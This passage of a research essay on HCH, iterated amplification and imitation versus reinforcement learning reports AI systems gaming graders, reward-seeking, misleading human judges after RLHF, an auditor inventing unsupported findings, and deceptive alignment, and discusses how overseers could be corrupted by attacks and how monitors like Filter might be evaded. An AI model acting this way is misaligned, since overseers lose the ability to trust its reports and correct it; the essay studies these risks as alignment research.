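In this account, imitation sets how common each behaviour is at the start, and the reward then makes it more or less common. Beam's developers found that the model's behaviour after supervised training, which is a form of imitation, helped predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning. But some behaviours relevant to alignment became dramatically more or less common during reinforcement learning, and predictions improved when they also took into account how much reward each behaviour received. A safety check on the imitation-trained model can therefore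 miss a rare behaviour that the reward will later reinforce.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Asking "What will the grader check?" can help a model earn reward in all of 1,000 environments, while a trick that works in one of them earns reward only when that environment comes up.

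*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough task variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more variety it takes. This is awkward for developers because adding more varied tasks is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues note that this remedy may not work on a model that correctly guesses what each new grader wants.

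### Imitation and reinforcement in the same model

Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, so outsiders can look for the effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the model may be less able than o3 to reason about its graders. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers doesn't always have this effect, and one production run of o3 is weak evidence for a general rule.

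A related habit did change during Olmo 3's training. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracks how often the model remarks that somebody may be testing it. Such remarks were rare in pretraining, at about 1%. They became much more common with supervised training, fell sharply when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled them. A reward-seeking model needs some awareness of being tested, though a model can have that awareness without trying to please a grader. The first increase came from supervised training, which is a form of imitation, so imitation doesn't reliably prevent this awareness.

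The evidence about human judges is in dispute. Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, without improving the answers. After the training, people with limited time to check approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* objects to the choice of rewards. In the programming task, for instance, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, with no human preferences involved. The critics also tried and failed to reproduce one of the settings. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training on human feedback, although rewarding a model for passing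 two easy tests is still optimising for a poor judge.

Optimising for a judge can do less harm when the judge compares two attempts instead of scoring each on its own, because this can make the judge harder to fool. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the judge scored each investigation on its own, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had the judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included nothing to find in half of the training cases. Audit quality rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of a much larger model, and the score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6.

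### A comparison that is missing

Most of this evidence concerns training. The exceptions are the best-of-n half of the 2022 scaling laws and the choice among 1,860 solutions, which concern selection at run time and leave the model unchanged. A user who distrusts the judge can draw fewer samples, but that doesn't help if the model has already learned to score well with its grader. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promises without anyone choosing among its answers, so removing search at run time would not have helped.

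None of these experiments compares a system optimised for a judge with an equally capable one that, like HCH, answers without search. MONA still trains for approval. The supervised models that developers use as starting points imitate ordinary demonstrations, not a person who consults copies of the model. They are also usually less capable than the models produced from them by reinforcement learning. This confounds the comparison, because a model may fail to exploit a judge's weakness only because it hasn't found it.

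A fair test would need a task on which both kinds of system score equally well with a reliable judge that neither was trained against. Researchers could then show the same answers to a weaker judge and count how many wrong answers it accepts from each system. The toy tasks in Christiano and colleagues' experiments on iterated amplification wouldn't work for this, because every answer is plainly right or wrong and so couldn't fool a judge.

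## Does search return inside the tree?

A person in HCH can ask the other copies for anything they can put into words, including "try every possible answer and tell me which is best." Saunders had this in mind when he said that an imitated overseer could set up a search over all possible answers. The size of the tree makes his objection stronger, because copies can share the work of comparing a trillion answers, which someone working alone would give up on.

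### One question, two trees

Suppose a town council asks HCH for a 200-character plan to reduce deaths on its roads, and the copies can look up the town's records.

The first copy might start by asking where and how people have died, and learn that most were pedestrians crossing two wide roads at night. It then asks what has reduced such deaths elsewhere, learns about street lighting, crossings and lower speed limits, and asks what each would cost. Copies further down split these questions again. The first copy finally recommends lighting and crossings on the two roads. The copies, perhaps a dozen in all, compared three measures, but they got those measures from evidence about the problem.

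The first copy could instead hand out this instruction, starting with an empty text:

```
BEST(beginning):
    if the beginning is 200 characters long, return it
    for each letter of the alphabet, and the space:
        ask a copy for BEST(beginning + that character)
    read the 27 replies and return the one that looks like the best plan
```

The bottom level of this tree has 27^200 copies, or about 10^286, which the definition of HCH allows. The copies at the bottom return the text they received, and each of the others reads 27 short texts and picks one. No single copy does anything alarming, but together they search every possible answer. If some text would win every comparison it entered, the tree returns it, whether it wins because it is a good plan or because it confuses whoever reads it.

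Suppose each of the dozen copies in the first tree has a 0.1% chance of writing something misleading, as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one does is 1.2%. In the second tree, how often people write misleading things no longer matters, because the candidates include texts that no person would write.

A search can also start without anyone intending it. Christiano gives an example in *Universality and security amplification*. One copy asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks what behaviour is best according to those values. Each question sounds sensible, but answering one after the other optimises for a description that may be wrong. Christiano concludes that the people in the tree need both good sense and an understanding of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. He expects this to go well only if researchers make progress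 on the theory.

### Rules that nobody has written

Demski describes the problem in *Recursive Quantilizers II* as a fine line between capability and safety. A big HCH tree can do a vast range of tasks if the person has a good strategy, but the tree is safe only if the person follows restrictions, such as not simulating an unrestricted search through a large space of hypotheses. Nobody has yet worked out a full set of restrictions that would make the tree safe without making it too weak.

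The road example shows why this is hard. A rule against enumerating texts would stop the second tree, but it wouldn't stop someone from asking what behaviour is best according to the user's values. A rule against comparing options would stop both, but it would also stop the first copy from choosing between lighting and speed limits.

Saunders thinks people feel too safe about HCH because they picture the wrong sort of person in it. They imagine Bob, a worker hired online to answer questions, who means well, reasons as people do, and writes messages that others can read. Saunders would find it hard to trust a large tree of Bobs, since they might hand control to an unsafe computation, deliberately or by accident. He describes two alternatives in which safety comes mainly from the preparation done by a safety team led by Alice. The team could replace Bob with a lookup table of 100 million queries,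 each with the right sub-questions and some simple code to combine the replies. Or it could write a manual and train Bob to follow it, which would in effect make him a compressed version of a table too large to write out.

Dai replied that this gives up one attraction of Christiano's approach, which was that a system could learn to reason in ways people endorse, without researchers having to foresee every critical problem. Saunders agreed to some extent. The team could make the table more robust by adding misspelled versions of each question and a thousand sanity checks, and Bob could recognise a typing error that the table would miss. But the team would still need a way to correct every kind of mistake in the reasoning.

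Hubinger concluded instead that if people can't do complex tasks without running arbitrary programs, then forbidding such programs makes HCH less competitive, meaning less able than rival systems, but doesn't make it unaligned. He accepted that there were many good reasons to doubt that HCH is competitive. Dai replied with the arithmetic-only HCH to show that a claim about HCH's alignment means little until somebody specifies a level of ability. Hubinger preferred to specify the person and the instructions, because "we don't really know what weird things you might need to do" to reach a given level.

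That remark supports Dai's case more than Hubinger's, because the weird things might include the searches that the instructions forbid. A developer who needs a certain level of ability has to know whether any single set of instructions can provide both that ability and safety. Hubinger's argument doesn't settle this.

### Who should do the searching?

Christiano and Dai argued about this when Dai raised his worry that long training runs could exploit the overseer's weaknesses. Dai suspected that learned reward models had held up in published experiments only because researchers hadn't yet used enough computing power to break them.

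Christiano thought a KL penalty or his "meeting halfway" scheme might help, though both seemed tricky. He mainly argued that developers have to fix the overseer's weaknesses anyway, for two reasons. First, searching over many actions for the highest-scoring one is a good algorithm, and a system needs to be able to use it at run time to be competitive. Second, amplification optimises even without training on approval, because it amplifies the optimisation that individual people do.

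Dai accepted that the overseer would search, but thought this was likely to be safer than the search in training. The overseer knows what situation calls for the search. It can decide how many candidates to test and avoid generating ones that might trigger a flaw in the scoring. Reinforcement learning searches blindly, and the designers have to choose its safeguards in advance and apply them to every situation.

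The flawed judge from earlier gives each of them some support. An overseer who compares only ten answers returns a misleading one 1% of the time, whereas unlimited training always ends with a misleading answer. Being able to stop therefore helps a great deal. But the same overseer returns an excellent answer only 9.5% of the time, and comparing more answers raises the rate of misleading answers as well as excellent ones. Only a better judge improves both figures, which is Christiano's point. The small risks also add up in a tree. If 100 copies each run the ten-answer search, the chance that at least one of them returns a misleading answer is 63%.

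Dai asked which solution Christiano found most promising. Christiano said he mostly hoped to rely on security amplification, a way of making a group harder to corrupt than any of its members. Dai had already been assuming something like it, but worried it might add new flaws, because breaking tasks into sub-tasks is a kind of programming and programmers make mistakes.

### How one bad input spreads

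Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it behaves cooperatively: it is honest, follows instructions, volunteers useful information and helps people correct mistakes. He describes two ways a normally corrigible person might stop cooperating. The first is a random failure, such as an irresistible urge, on one day in a million, to watch the world burn. The second is an "attack", a sequence of messages that reliably makes the person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage.

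Random failures are the easier problem. In the tree of 1.1 billion person-days described earlier, about 1,100 copies would be having a bad day. If three copies answered each question separately and the majority decided, the majority could be wrong only if at least two of them failed on the same question. The chance is about 3 in a trillion for each question, and about 0.3% that it happens anywhere in the tree.

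Voting doesn't help against an attack, because every copy is the same person. If an argument corrupts one copy of Christiano, it corrupts all ten copies who read it. A corrupted copy can also spread the argument through its answer, which the copy above reads, and through its sub-questions, which the copies below read. Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, notes that the first corruption could come from the original question or happen by chance, and that it becomes more likely as more copies work on a problem. Search makes it more likely still, because the second tree in the road example writes out every attack of exactly 200 characters and shows each one to a copy whose job is to judge it.

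### Showing each person very little

Christiano proposes limiting what each copy can read as a defence. Saunders calls this low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, can read as much of the input as time allows, and can look at the results of any task they delegate. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, and uses the pointers that Ought describes to pass on everything else without reading it.

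How small the set must be depends on how many messages developers can check for attacks. Christiano estimated that one person thinking up a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people 2 million. If they looked for attacks with some skill, he suspected they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by sampling at random. So he thought it practical to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random queries contain an attack on a careful and well-briefed person, and he would be surprised if they did. He felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, but didn't know where between them attacks would start to appear.

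Saunders worked out what these numbers would let a person see at one time:

| Kind of input | Set of 10⁸ | Set of 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |

Ordinary English allows more words because most combinations of words never occur in it.

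Meta-execution is Christiano's method for answering a long question through such a small window. He illustrates it with someone who fails whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". A copy given a sentence containing this phrase sees only a message such as "the sentence with list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer. Other copies each look at one word and answer questions about it. The first copy can then work out that the sentence says somebody lacks a certain property, and that the property is performing a certain action, without seeing the words together.

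Another copy might still write the phrase by accident later. The copies can reduce this risk by choosing their wording partly at random, so an attacker can't easily force a particular unusual phrase to appear. Christiano thought this would make the attacker's task much harder, because the attacker would have to create a situation in which the copies were likely to say the phrase themselves, instead of just saying it to them.

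### Security amplification

Security amplification repeats this step. Suppose every query that is too simple to divide further is also simpler than the simplest attack on one person, and therefore safe. The group can then break a query that would corrupt an individual into pieces too simple to corrupt anyone, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on a person. A group made of such groups should be harder still to attack, and after enough rounds no attack would be simple enough for anyone to find.

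This works only if sub-questions are simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano tried to make that precise by imagining that he picks queries at random, using any method that isn't actively malicious. If μ(Q) is the chance that he picks Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so rarer queries are more complex. Half the time, he picks a query by first picking another query at random and then taking one of the N sub-questions that arise in answering it. "When did [a] happen?" could come from "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or from "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Adding up over all the parent questions Qᵢ that could lead to a sub-question Q′ gives

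μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N

If no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of that sum, Q′ is at least as likely as any of its parents, and so no more complex. With N = 16 the limit is 1/32, so a sub-question has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. In other words, a copy who sees the sub-question should have little chance of guessing which parent it came from.

Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected that somebody could find a better one. He also described an attack that might survive every round. Suppose an argument is wrong but convincing. If the copies evaluate it abstractly, checking whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without reading them, they may notice it shouldn't have persuaded them. But the record of their evaluation might look convincing too, and so might the record of that evaluation, and so on. He found it hard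 to think of a bad argument with this property and wasn't sure anyone should call such an argument unreasonable, but a large search over texts would be a good way to find one.

Christiano allowed for search in the system. He hoped that a secure overseer could provide the scores for an extensive search, and in 2016 he considered this one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of search without losing alignment. He later added a note saying that meta-execution clearly couldn't provide the security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible. Even if it worked, it would remove only the weaknesses that come from the human, and the learning process can introduce others.

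### What the small window costs

Some abilities can be lost when a task is split into small pieces. In an example Dai proposed, a person has learned French from many sentences and can translate well, but can't explain how. If nobody is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may retain no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss, which results in what he called an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hoped that large groups of such overseers could still become arbitrarily capable if they learned to make good use of outside sources, including human translators.

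Because the set of messages is finite, a lookup table of the person's responses could in principle replace the person. Saunders argues that anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could. Alice's team would need to know how to divide tasks safely before training started, and would even need an explicit method for answering open philosophical questions. With high-bandwidth oversight, the team could leave at least some of these problems to the overseer's judgement at run time.

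Christiano had some evidence that small windows allow more than one might expect. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows and the judge may look at only one pixel. One debater says that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and keeps making narrower claims until the debaters disagree about a single pixel. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could classify the picture by following the same steps in reverse. However, three informal rounds are weak evidence, and people don't recognise cats by working through such steps.

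In the hardest cases, the system falls back on methods that the rules were meant to forbid. Saunders suggests that a low-bandwidth system might recover lost performance by searching over possible solutions. For translation, one participant in these discussions saw no option except having the copies carry out a neural translator's calculations step by step, each acting as a "human transistor" who ignores everything they know about French. That amounts to running an arbitrary program, which Hubinger wanted to tell people not to do. Letting people read freely risks an attack, but letting them read almost nothing means depending on programs and searches that none of them understands. Hubinger favoured high-bandwidth oversight because he doubted that the low-bandwidth kind could do much.

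Interest in security amplification and meta-execution seems to have faded. A reader who later searched the forum LessWrong found only one passing reference to either in the previous three years.

### Optimisation that nobody in the tree intended

Even if every copy follows the rules and nobody sends in an attack, Christiano thought that harmful reasoning might arise in a large enough tree. Copies pass phrases, arguments and methods to one another, and those that are repeated more often become more common, much as successful genes do. A January 2020 issue of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter explains the concern with a tree of 10^100 people. Selection among ideas in such a tree should be far stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. It would be a search that no copy had started, and it could produce patterns that pursue goals of their own.

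Christiano's answer depends on universality. A system is universal with respect to a class of computations if we would trust its beliefs whatever those computations believed. Shah gives the example of a program that is supposed to write original fiction but plagiarises from a book. An overseer who can't search every book may miss the plagiarism, but a universal overseer would catch it because it knows everything the program knows, including where the text came from.

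Christiano's formal version compares the overseer's beliefs, E₁, with any beliefs, E₂, that someone could reasonably ascribe to the computation. Write E for our own expectations, X for the quantity in question and Φ for some limited information about E₁ and E₂. The overseer's beliefs dominate if, for every such X and Φ,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

Suppose we learn that the overseer gives a plan a 70% chance of working and that the computation's hidden estimate is 20%. If the equation holds, our own estimate is 70%, because we expect the overseer to have already accounted for any relevant information in the computation.

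If HCH were universal in this sense, it could check its own work. Christiano proposed doing this with two procedures that call each other, Filtered-HCH and Filter. Filtered-HCH answers questions as HCH does, but sends a transcript of its work to Filter before returning anything. Filter uses Filtered-HCH to find the best argument that the transcript is problematic, and then to judge whether that argument is good enough to reject it. Filter does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the transcript fails, Filtered-HCH returns a blank symbol instead of an answer. *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021) later refined the idea of universality to explain this check.

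The check works well against random failures. Suppose a computation turns malicious one time in a million, and each check, which needs a larger budget, does so 100 times as often. Two of the three checks would then fail together about 3 times in 100 million. An input that reliably corrupts people is harder to guard against, since it could corrupt all three. The hope is that harmful reasoning built out of well-meaning people can occupy only a small part of the computation, and that a smaller tree, in which the same reasoning couldn't arise, could detect it. Shah said he didn't understand this part and wanted a concrete example of how such reasoning could arise.

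Filter also includes a search for the best argument against a transcript. Shah pointed out that the definition of universality doesn't rule out convincing but invalid arguments, since it requires only that we trust the overseer. He thought, but wasn't sure, that Christiano meant to guard against such arguments by limiting what each person reads and by using Filter. But limiting what people read also limits what they know, and an overseer who lacks knowledge we have can't be universal from our point of view. Christiano suggested judging universality from the point of view of someone equally limited. He thought this was probably all right, though "definitely subtle".

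Hubinger found another gap. Training might compress a search for ways to betray the overseer into something like a lookup table inside the network. Nobody would ascribe beliefs to a lookup table, so an overseer could be universal with respect to the finished model and still miss the danger. The overseer would have to understand the whole training process to catch it.

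## Could a system trained only to imitate still be dangerous?

Nobody can run HCH, so developers would have to use a model trained to imitate it. Such a model could be dangerous even if HCH were perfectly safe. It might predict people well while pursuing some other goal, or it might simply imitate them with small flaws that become serious when a billion copies work together.

### Goals inside a predictor

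Predicting what an engineer will type next may require working out what the engineer wants to build and how to build it. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to simulate someone doing means-end reasoning (choosing actions because they lead to a goal) must contain the ability to do such reasoning. In 2008 he had made a related argument that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that the part that decides has the goal of predicting accurately. That part might try to seize resources, since most goals are easier to reach with more of them.

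A third possibility is deceptive alignment, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* described mainly for reinforcement learning. With imitation, the worry is that the model contains a process with its own goal, which predicts well during training because it has inferred that bad predictions would lead training to change it. It would then pursue its goal only after training ends. Testing the predictions during training would not distinguish this model from one that only imitates.

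### Copies that are nearly right

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, accepts that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. Yudkowsky valued this because it would solve a problem with ordinary training. For example, developers who want a program that solves a Rubik's cube can easily test whether it does, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy programmer wouldn't add that hidden function.

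The safety of an inexact copy depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky thought that a copy exactly like Christiano but 5 IQ points dumber would probably be safe. A copy that passes for human in conversation offers no protection against anything a human judge can't detect. He also expected that a system able to copy a person exactly would already be a superintelligence, so developers would have to trust it before they could use the scheme to make AI trustworthy.

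He also denied that a system inherits the good intentions of its parts. If well-meaning people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, their intentions have no effect on the result.

Christiano replied that he didn't rely on exact imitation. He would accept copies that "mess up all over the place" as long as they didn't carry out harmful optimisation, which he hoped to detect through informed oversight. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and in a later discussion he predicted that imperfect copies, scaled up to do vast amounts of work, would kill everyone, and that schemes like HCH would fail long before anyone had faithful copies.

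### The case that imitation is safe

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind disagree in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. Since training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from a human, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument. They reject all six arguments they examine, including the three above.

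The reply to the argument about attention is that the goal-directed part would have no reason to look for a way out of the computer. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do. The simplest adequate model covers only the computation that produces the prediction, because a choice has no visible effect outside the computer before that computation finishes. The predictor must know a great deal about the Earth to predict people, but modeling how each possible choice would change the Earth adds complexity that no past observation supports.

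Cohen and Hutter point out that a routine for means-end reasoning needs a goal, a list of available actions and an account of their effects. Suppose the predictor simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments. The routine returns a list of emails and payments, which the predictor uses to guess what the person will do. The argument contains no reason why any part of the predictor would carry out the plan.

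They have two replies to deceptive alignment. The first is that the hidden process would have to believe that it belongs to a program that persists after the next training step, and predicting accurately doesn't require this belief. The second is that the process couldn't protect itself from training. The model must contain machinery that works out what the person would do, and during training the hidden process does nothing useful except approve the result. Gradient steps would therefore tend to replace the process with something simpler or reuse its weights for better prediction. They concede that this second reply is not decisive, because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if the hidden process and the prediction machinery share weights.

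The reply about beliefs looks weaker for models trained on large amounts of text, which can learn about AI training from what people write about it. For instance, supervised training made Olmo 3's outputs mention much more often that somebody might be testing it. Such a remark is not a hidden goal, and *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) judged that the predictive training of language models appeared to resist inner alignment failures. Cohen and Hutter show that none of these stories follows just from a model being good at imitation, but they do not show that imitators are safe.

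### From one person to a tree

In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett objected that no human has taken over the world because no human could, so there is "zero data" on what people would do with that much power. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but only because he doubted they would become very powerful. Vasco Grilo replied that few people seek such power and that, even if they had it, the vast majority wouldn't want extinction. Geoffrey Miller added that some people do want it, so it matters who is imitated.

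Barnett's objection matters more for HCH than for a copy of one person, because HCH is supposed to do what no person can. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) see no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it imitates. HCH's extra ability has to come from the tree, which developers could build in two ways.

Developers could train a model on ordinary people and run it a billion times. Cohen and Hutter's argument would cover each answer, because each would imitate a human. It wouldn't cover the tree as a whole, because the tree would draw on 3 million years of thought, which no human has ever been able to do.

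Nobody has a recording of HCH's full behaviour to train on, so with iterated amplification each model would instead imitate a person who consults the previous model. The replies about hidden processes still apply because training still rewards only prediction, but the premise about humans no longer applies because the demonstrator is now partly a machine. If the previous model has a rare dangerous behaviour, a good imitator will learn it.

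*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a more formal guarantee. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, the guarantee limits how likely it can become with the imitator in charge. The imitator can ask the demonstrator what to do, and needs to ask less often over time. An imitator of HCH has no demonstrator to ask. A person assisted by the current model could be the demonstrator for one round, but the guarantee would then compare each new model with a demonstrator that includes the previous model. Small increases in risk could build up over many rounds, as they can in recursive quantilization.

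The case for imitation also doesn't extend to a model that developers later train with reinforcement learning. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty for drifting from the original imitator doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when that imitator is an ideal statistical predictor of a trusted policy.

### A model that cares only about its next answer

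Hubinger doesn't think ordinary imitation is safe either. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he said that a model known only to behave like a certain person is clearly not safe to amplify and probably not safe to train, because it probably has some other objective that happens to produce similar behaviour.

He wants a model whose only objective is to give the answer HCH would give. He calls such a model myopic because its objective concerns only its next action, not the action's consequences. The model may still reason about the distant future, since HCH's answer may depend on it. But it shouldn't try to acquire more computers to improve its imitation, because nothing that happens afterwards counts towards the objective.

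Good answers can't prove that a model is myopic, since a deceptive model would also give them. Hubinger therefore wants developers to inspect the model's workings throughout training for a property that rules out deception, and he proposes myopia as that property.

Yudkowsky doubted that this separates safety from ability. If a system's plans reliably produce chosen effects far in the future, then something in the system must have reasoned about those effects. A commenter, dxu, concluded that a faithful imitation of a process that would deceive people will deceive them too. Hubinger agreed, and said the solution is to imitate only a process that wouldn't deceive people. He thinks HCH is such a process, and would simply run it if it weren't so inefficient. His answer therefore depends on HCH being safe, which is uncertain if the people in it can set up searches.

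Richard Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning anyway. Hubinger accepted that ordinary training would probably produce the wrong objective, but thought myopia was easier to specify than obedience. As evidence, he offered LCDT, a decision theory under which an agent assumes its actions can't influence other agents. Joe Collman replied that a simulation of HCH is full of agents. An LCDT agent would assume that adjusting one part of its simulation couldn't affect the simulated people, so he expected it to be "too broken to do anything useful."

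Hubinger doubted that HCH was capable enough, so he also suggested more powerful objectives. One was to have the model find the hypothesis with the highest score, calculated by multiplying HCH's judgement of its plausibility by how well it fits the data. This would make the model more capable by bringing back a search for the highest score.

### A billion answers

Even honest imitators that made only one mistake per million answers would make about 1,100 mistakes in the tree of 1.1 billion answers described earlier. How much these mistakes matter depends on how often a wrong answer makes the answer above it wrong too.

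Suppose each copy above the bottom level reads ten replies, and each wrong reply has a chance s of making that copy's own answer wrong. Let e be the rate of new faults and w the share of wrong answers one level down. While these numbers are small, the share of wrong answers at the next level is about

e + 10 · s · w

If s is 5%, the error rate halves at each level, and the answer at the top is wrong about twice in a million. If s is 50%, the error rate grows about fivefold at each level, and the answer at the top is wrong about 88% of the time. The turning point is s = 10%, so a tree can tolerate many faults if its members catch more than nine in ten of the wrong replies they read.

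Voting can remove faults before they spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule that keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead. If each sample is independently right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Applied to every question in the tree, the formula gives the following results.

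| Error rate of one sample | Faults in the tree without voting | Lead required (k) | Chance of any fault with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,100 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 11 million | 6 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 111 million | 12 | 0.4% |

Even very unreliable copies could therefore form a reliable tree, if their faults were independent. But suppose one question in 100 million leads every copy to the same wrong answer. The tree would contain about 11 such questions, and voting could not correct them, however large the required lead. Voting can also make a shared fault worse. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a 12-vote lead makes that answer win more than 99% of the time.

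For Meyerson and colleagues, the condition is that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. They also discard badly formatted replies, because a formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning is wrong too. This can reduce shared errors, but it doesn't catch mistakes in well-formatted replies. Copies of one network have the same weights, so they probably share many blind spots. They would also share any deceptive process that training had produced.

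Checking helps most when the checker doesn't share the model's faults. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies networks with checkers that may time out but never approve a false claim, such as a program that verifies proofs. A group of proof steps passes only if every step in it is sound. When a group fails, the network can identify the bad step only once other checks have cleared the rest. Enough overlapping checks can make up for many missing replies, but the theory doesn't cover confidently wrong answers or correlated failures. No program can verify a town council's road-safety plan, so a tree would have to use more copies of the same model to check it.

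## How far does splitting problems up get, in experiments?

Even a tree of perfectly reliable copies would be of little use if people couldn't divide hard questions into parts small enough for one copy. In a thought experiment from Ought's *Factored Cognition*, each copy has 15 minutes and can delegate up to 100 tasks, so the first level of helpers can add up to 25 hours of work and the next up to 2,500. The first experiments used volunteers instead of copies and had far fewer hours available.

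### Ten minutes at a time

From September to November 2018, 103 programmers took part in a relay to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that require some insight and a working program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each problem. In the relay, each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

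That count makes the relay look worse than it was. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems got no more time than one person would have needed. Only 25 of the 40 had chains of more than five players. But the longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it. Their code had a mistake in a single line that no player found in their ten minutes, and this was probably the reason they failed.

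One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes that gave no clear next step. They made the most progress when the notes described a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players started to mark which notes their successors could skip, and some spent their turns tidying up and writing out next steps. So the relay worked best when an earlier player had already found a good way to split the problem.

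The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than people working alone. They made no controlled comparison, and they thought that players might improve with practice. Every player in a relay inherits the whole problem, whereas each copy in HCH sees only its own question. The players decided for themselves how to split the problem up. Nobody collected rival answers and picked the best, although players could check on Project Euler whether an answer was right.

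### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could check reasoning that someone else had split into steps. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges never saw the review. They saw one step at a time, without the others, and estimated how likely its conclusion was given the evidence. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

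| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The judges disagreed so widely that the result depended heavily on this choice. With another setting, accuracy on the deepest trees fell to 55%. Ought also didn't find a clear difference between the second and third rows, so the experiment can't show that deeper trees do better.

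The rule that every step must pass is harder to meet in larger trees. The deepest trees had 4.2 steps on average. If each step of a true claim's tree passed or failed independently, judges would have to pass about 81% of steps to accept 42% of true claims. At that rate, they would accept only 1.5% of true claims whose trees had 20 steps. To accept 42% of those claims, they would have to pass 96% of steps. Ought hoped that trees with five levels would eventually work reliably. HCH doesn't have to use this rule, since a copy who receives a weak argument can ask for another.

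Under one typical setting, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges failed to notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. Short quotations could also mislead. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and in the quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review showed that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may convey that a film is good by describing its scenes at length, without saying so in any one sentence.

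The experts, who had read everything, decided how to split up the question, and the method did not search over answers. Splitting up a question is harder for people who have to do it before they understand the question.

### What companies show about dividing work

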